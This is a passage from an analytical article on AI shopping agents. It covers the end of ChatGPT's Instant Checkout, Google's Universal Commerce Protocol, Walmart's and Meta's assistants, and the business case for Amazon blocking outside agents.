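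Shoppers weren't keen on buying through ChatGPT either. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reports a conversion rate below 1%, compared with an average of 3% to 4% in online shopping. The rate may be the share of people who saw the buy button and bought something. The comparison may be unfair, since someone asking ChatGPT about rucksacks may be further from buying than someone already in a shop. But OpenAI's staff had noticed that people researched products in ChatGPT without buying them there, according to reporting by The Information cited in Modern Retail (2026).

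Several people involved told Modern Retail and other outlets that the programme didn't drive sales. Retailers also wanted to keep control of the checkout. According to Forrester, Instant Checkout also had no information on whether items were in stock.

A purchase that starts in ChatGPT now usually goes as follows, based on OpenAI's changes in March:

- The shopper asks a question, and ChatGPT shows products that they can browse and compare.
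- The shopper picks one and goes to the retailer's own checkout. For Shopify merchants, the plan was to open the shop inside ChatGPT's mobile app or in a new browser tab, according to Retail Insight Network.
- The shopper pays the retailer there.

Retailers can also build apps that run inside ChatGPT. In mid-March, the only such app that let people complete an order was from Instacart, a grocery delivery company.

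The protocol is still in use, although the checkout it was built for has ended. The Keyword lists seven large retailers, including Target, Sephora, Best Buy and The Home Depot, that use it to supply ChatGPT with product information. These retailers handle payment themselves. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* concludes that ChatGPT now just refers people to shops, as search engines always have.

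### Google, Microsoft and a shared standard

Google backs a different standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it started in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair. According to The Paypers, it covers the whole purchase, from finding the product and filling the cart to payment and anything after the sale, and works with any payment company. A shopper could ask Gemini a question and pay without leaving the conversation, as they could in ChatGPT until March. The retailer has to support the protocol first, and few seem to have been ready in March, when a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools.

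Microsoft's Copilot was another of those tools. On 24 April, Microsoft joined the council that steers Google's protocol, along with Amazon, Meta, Salesforce and Stripe, according to Universal Commerce Protocol (2026). Microsoft evidently has an interest in a shared standard, though this doesn't show that Copilot already uses the protocol for every purchase. Stripe is now involved in both Google's protocol and OpenAI's, as are some retailers. Target and Wayfair, for instance, helped to found Google's, and they supply ChatGPT through OpenAI's.

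Shopifreaks' *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe Join The Universal Commerce Protocol* (2026) reports that Amazon's seat on the council prompted speculation that it might open its store to outside agents. Five months later, Amazon blocked the agent of Meta, another council member. When the new members joined, PPC Land (2026) had noted that they held very different views on how open such systems should be.

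Amazon might also take part because membership lets it influence rules it may one day have to follow, and because Buy for Me would probably make fewer mistakes if it could check directly with a shop whether an item was in stock.

### Walmart's choice

Walmart has its own assistant, Sparky, but also sells through other companies' assistants. It joined Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and later agreed to work with Muse. At a conference in Berkeley that same autumn, the economist Tyler Cowen asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether Amazon would make a similar deal. Altman replied, "If I were them, I would fight back."

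Walmart ended up dissatisfied with Instant Checkout. Daniel Danker, who leads its work on AI, called it "a very temporary moment in time" on the day OpenAI removed it. Walmart then planned to bring its own assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT. A customer could start by asking ChatGPT a general question and then continue with Sparky, which would handle the purchase.

Like Amazon, Walmart wants its own assistant to handle the sale. But Walmart is willing to put its assistant where people are already asking questions, while Amazon expects people to come to its store. Walmart also has less to lose from experimenting, because Amazon is the larger online retailer, with nearly 40% of US online spending.

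### Who gets the data, the money and the returns

The table compares the arrangements for an ordinary product. Instant Checkout is included because other assistants may still use a similar design.

| | Alexa for Shopping in Amazon's store | Instant Checkout, until March 2026 | ChatGPT with the retailer's checkout | Muse at a shop that accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Amazon has the conversation and the order | OpenAI had the conversation and at least some of the order, and the shop had the order | OpenAI has the conversation, and the retailer has the order | Meta has the conversation and a record of what Muse did, and the shop has the order |
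| Ads | Amazon shows them | The shopper didn't visit the shop, so its ads had no audience | OpenAI can show them in the chat, and the retailer on its own site | The shop can show them, but mostly to software |
| Money | Amazon gets the sale or a seller's fees, plus any ad revenue | The shop got the sale, and OpenAI planned to take a cut | The retailer gets the sale, and OpenAI can earn from ads | The shop gets the sale, and it is unclear whether Meta takes a fee |
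| Returns | Amazon or the seller | The shop | The retailer | The shop |

The retailers are cautious partly because of returns. If an assistant orders the wrong size, the shop has to take the item back, even though another company's software made the mistake. A shop that runs the checkout can at least show the customer a size chart before they pay.

The table also shows why the same outside agent could help a small shop but hurt Amazon. EMARKETER suggests that smaller retailers may welcome the extra visitors if those visitors buy, although agents that compare every shop could push these retailers to compete mainly on price. A small shop with no ads on its site loses little when an agent visits instead of a person, whereas Amazon loses the chance to earn from an ad as well as from the sale.

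### Where people start shopping

Modern Retail reported in November 2025 that 90% of Amazon's shoppers start their searches on its site. But in a February 2026 Forrester survey, 71% of US adults who use the internet said they had searched for products on Google in the past month, and 54% said they had done so on Amazon.

The 90% figure and Forrester's survey can both be true because they cover different people. The 90% figure covers Amazon's shoppers, so it leaves out someone who searched on Google and bought from Walmart. Forrester's survey covers everyone online, and people could name more than one place. Someone who looked up a kettle on Google and then bought it through Amazon's search bar would count for both.

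Forrester sees the survey as a sign that Amazon is losing ground, because a few years earlier Amazon had overtaken Google as the place where Americans were most likely to start looking. But the earlier finding was about where people looked first, while the new figures cover everywhere they looked in a month, so Amazon could still be the most common starting point. Asking the old question again would give a better comparison.

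ChatGPT came third in the survey in both Britain and the United States. It helps answer about 50 million shopping questions a day, according to a paper by OpenAI's economists cited by Modern Retail, though little of this research ended in a purchase inside ChatGPT.

### How the policy could cost Amazon sales

The main danger for Amazon is that people will choose a retailer before they search on Amazon. TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* warns that Amazon could lose its place as the default starting point for shopping. The writer dislikes shopping and uses Amazon because it is quick and familiar. An assistant that finds a good product at any retailer could appeal to this kind of customer.

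ChatGPT can't read Amazon's product pages, but it receives detailed product information from Target and Best Buy, so Amazon is at a disadvantage when someone asks ChatGPT for headphones. This could send valuable customers to Amazon's competitors. According to Fortune, the web traffic firm Similarweb has found early signs that people who come to a shop from ChatGPT are better informed and readier to buy than those who come from a Google search.

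By November 2025, about 36% of the visitors who reached Walmart's site through links on other sites came from ChatGPT, up from 20% in an earlier count. (Modern Retail's article says they came "from Walmart", which must be a slip.) Amazon's ads in ChatGPT suggest that it wants visitors from ChatGPT too.

Muse could add to the pressure. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up in about six weeks. More than a quarter of users had shopped with it, and the average purchase was above $200. Constantin reports that Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, sees Muse as a test for Amazon.

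### Why it may cost very little

The same figures look smaller as shares of total traffic or sales. Referrals of all kinds made up less than 5% of visits to Walmart's site, so ChatGPT accounted for less than 2%. If 2.5 million people had each made one $200 purchase through Muse, they would have spent $500 million, which is less than 1% of the roughly $68 billion that Amazon averaged in sales outside its cloud business every six weeks in 2025. The real number of purchases may be higher or lower, because Zuckerberg didn't say how many each person made, or whether everyone who "shopped" bought something. These figures support Jassy's claim that few customers do much shopping through outside agents, but they also show that the number can grow quickly.

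Most people still seem reluctant to use AI assistants for more than research. Only about one in five Americans who use them are open to ads in them, buying through them, or both, according to a Mod7 Research Strategy survey cited by EMARKETER. Retailers that joined Instant Checkout early gained few sales from it, so Amazon lost little by staying out.

Kaziukėnas, the independent analyst, told Modern Retail in 2025 that "there's no benefit for a platform like Amazon" in joining such schemes, since its shoppers already come to it directly. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands sell through AI agents, expects Amazon to resist for quite a while because it wants to be the internet's "front door" rather than its back end.

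Blocking an outside agent can earn Amazon more money even if it drives some customers away. As an invented example, suppose Amazon earns $10 from a typical order in its store, including $4 from ads, but only $6 if an agent places the order. If 100 customers want to use an agent and Amazon allows it, Amazon earns $600. If Amazon blocks the agent and 70 of them shop on Amazon themselves, it earns $700. Amazon earns less by blocking only if fewer than 60 do so. The result depends on how attached customers are to Amazon compared with their agent, and that attachment could change if an agent came to remember as much about them as Amazon does.

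Amazon could also change its position on outside agents. Sky Canaves, a retail analyst at EMARKETER, says Amazon cares less than it used to about whether people buy in its own store, as long as it gets a cut. It lets people buy its products through ads on TikTok and Pinterest, and its logistics business handles orders for competitors such as Walmart and Shein. A deal with an outside agent that paid Amazon for lost advertising revenue would fit this pattern.

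For now, Amazon seems to have a stronger case for keeping out agents that buy things than for hiding its product pages from ChatGPT. Few people want an agent to complete their purchases, but many already ask one what to buy. Amazon could let ChatGPT show its products and prices but still require customers to pay in its store, roughly as Target and Best Buy do. It would show those customers fewer ads, since they would skip the search results and go straight to a product page. But it would keep the order, the payment and the chance to introduce them to Alexa for Shopping, and it might not have to buy as many ads in ChatGPT to reach them.
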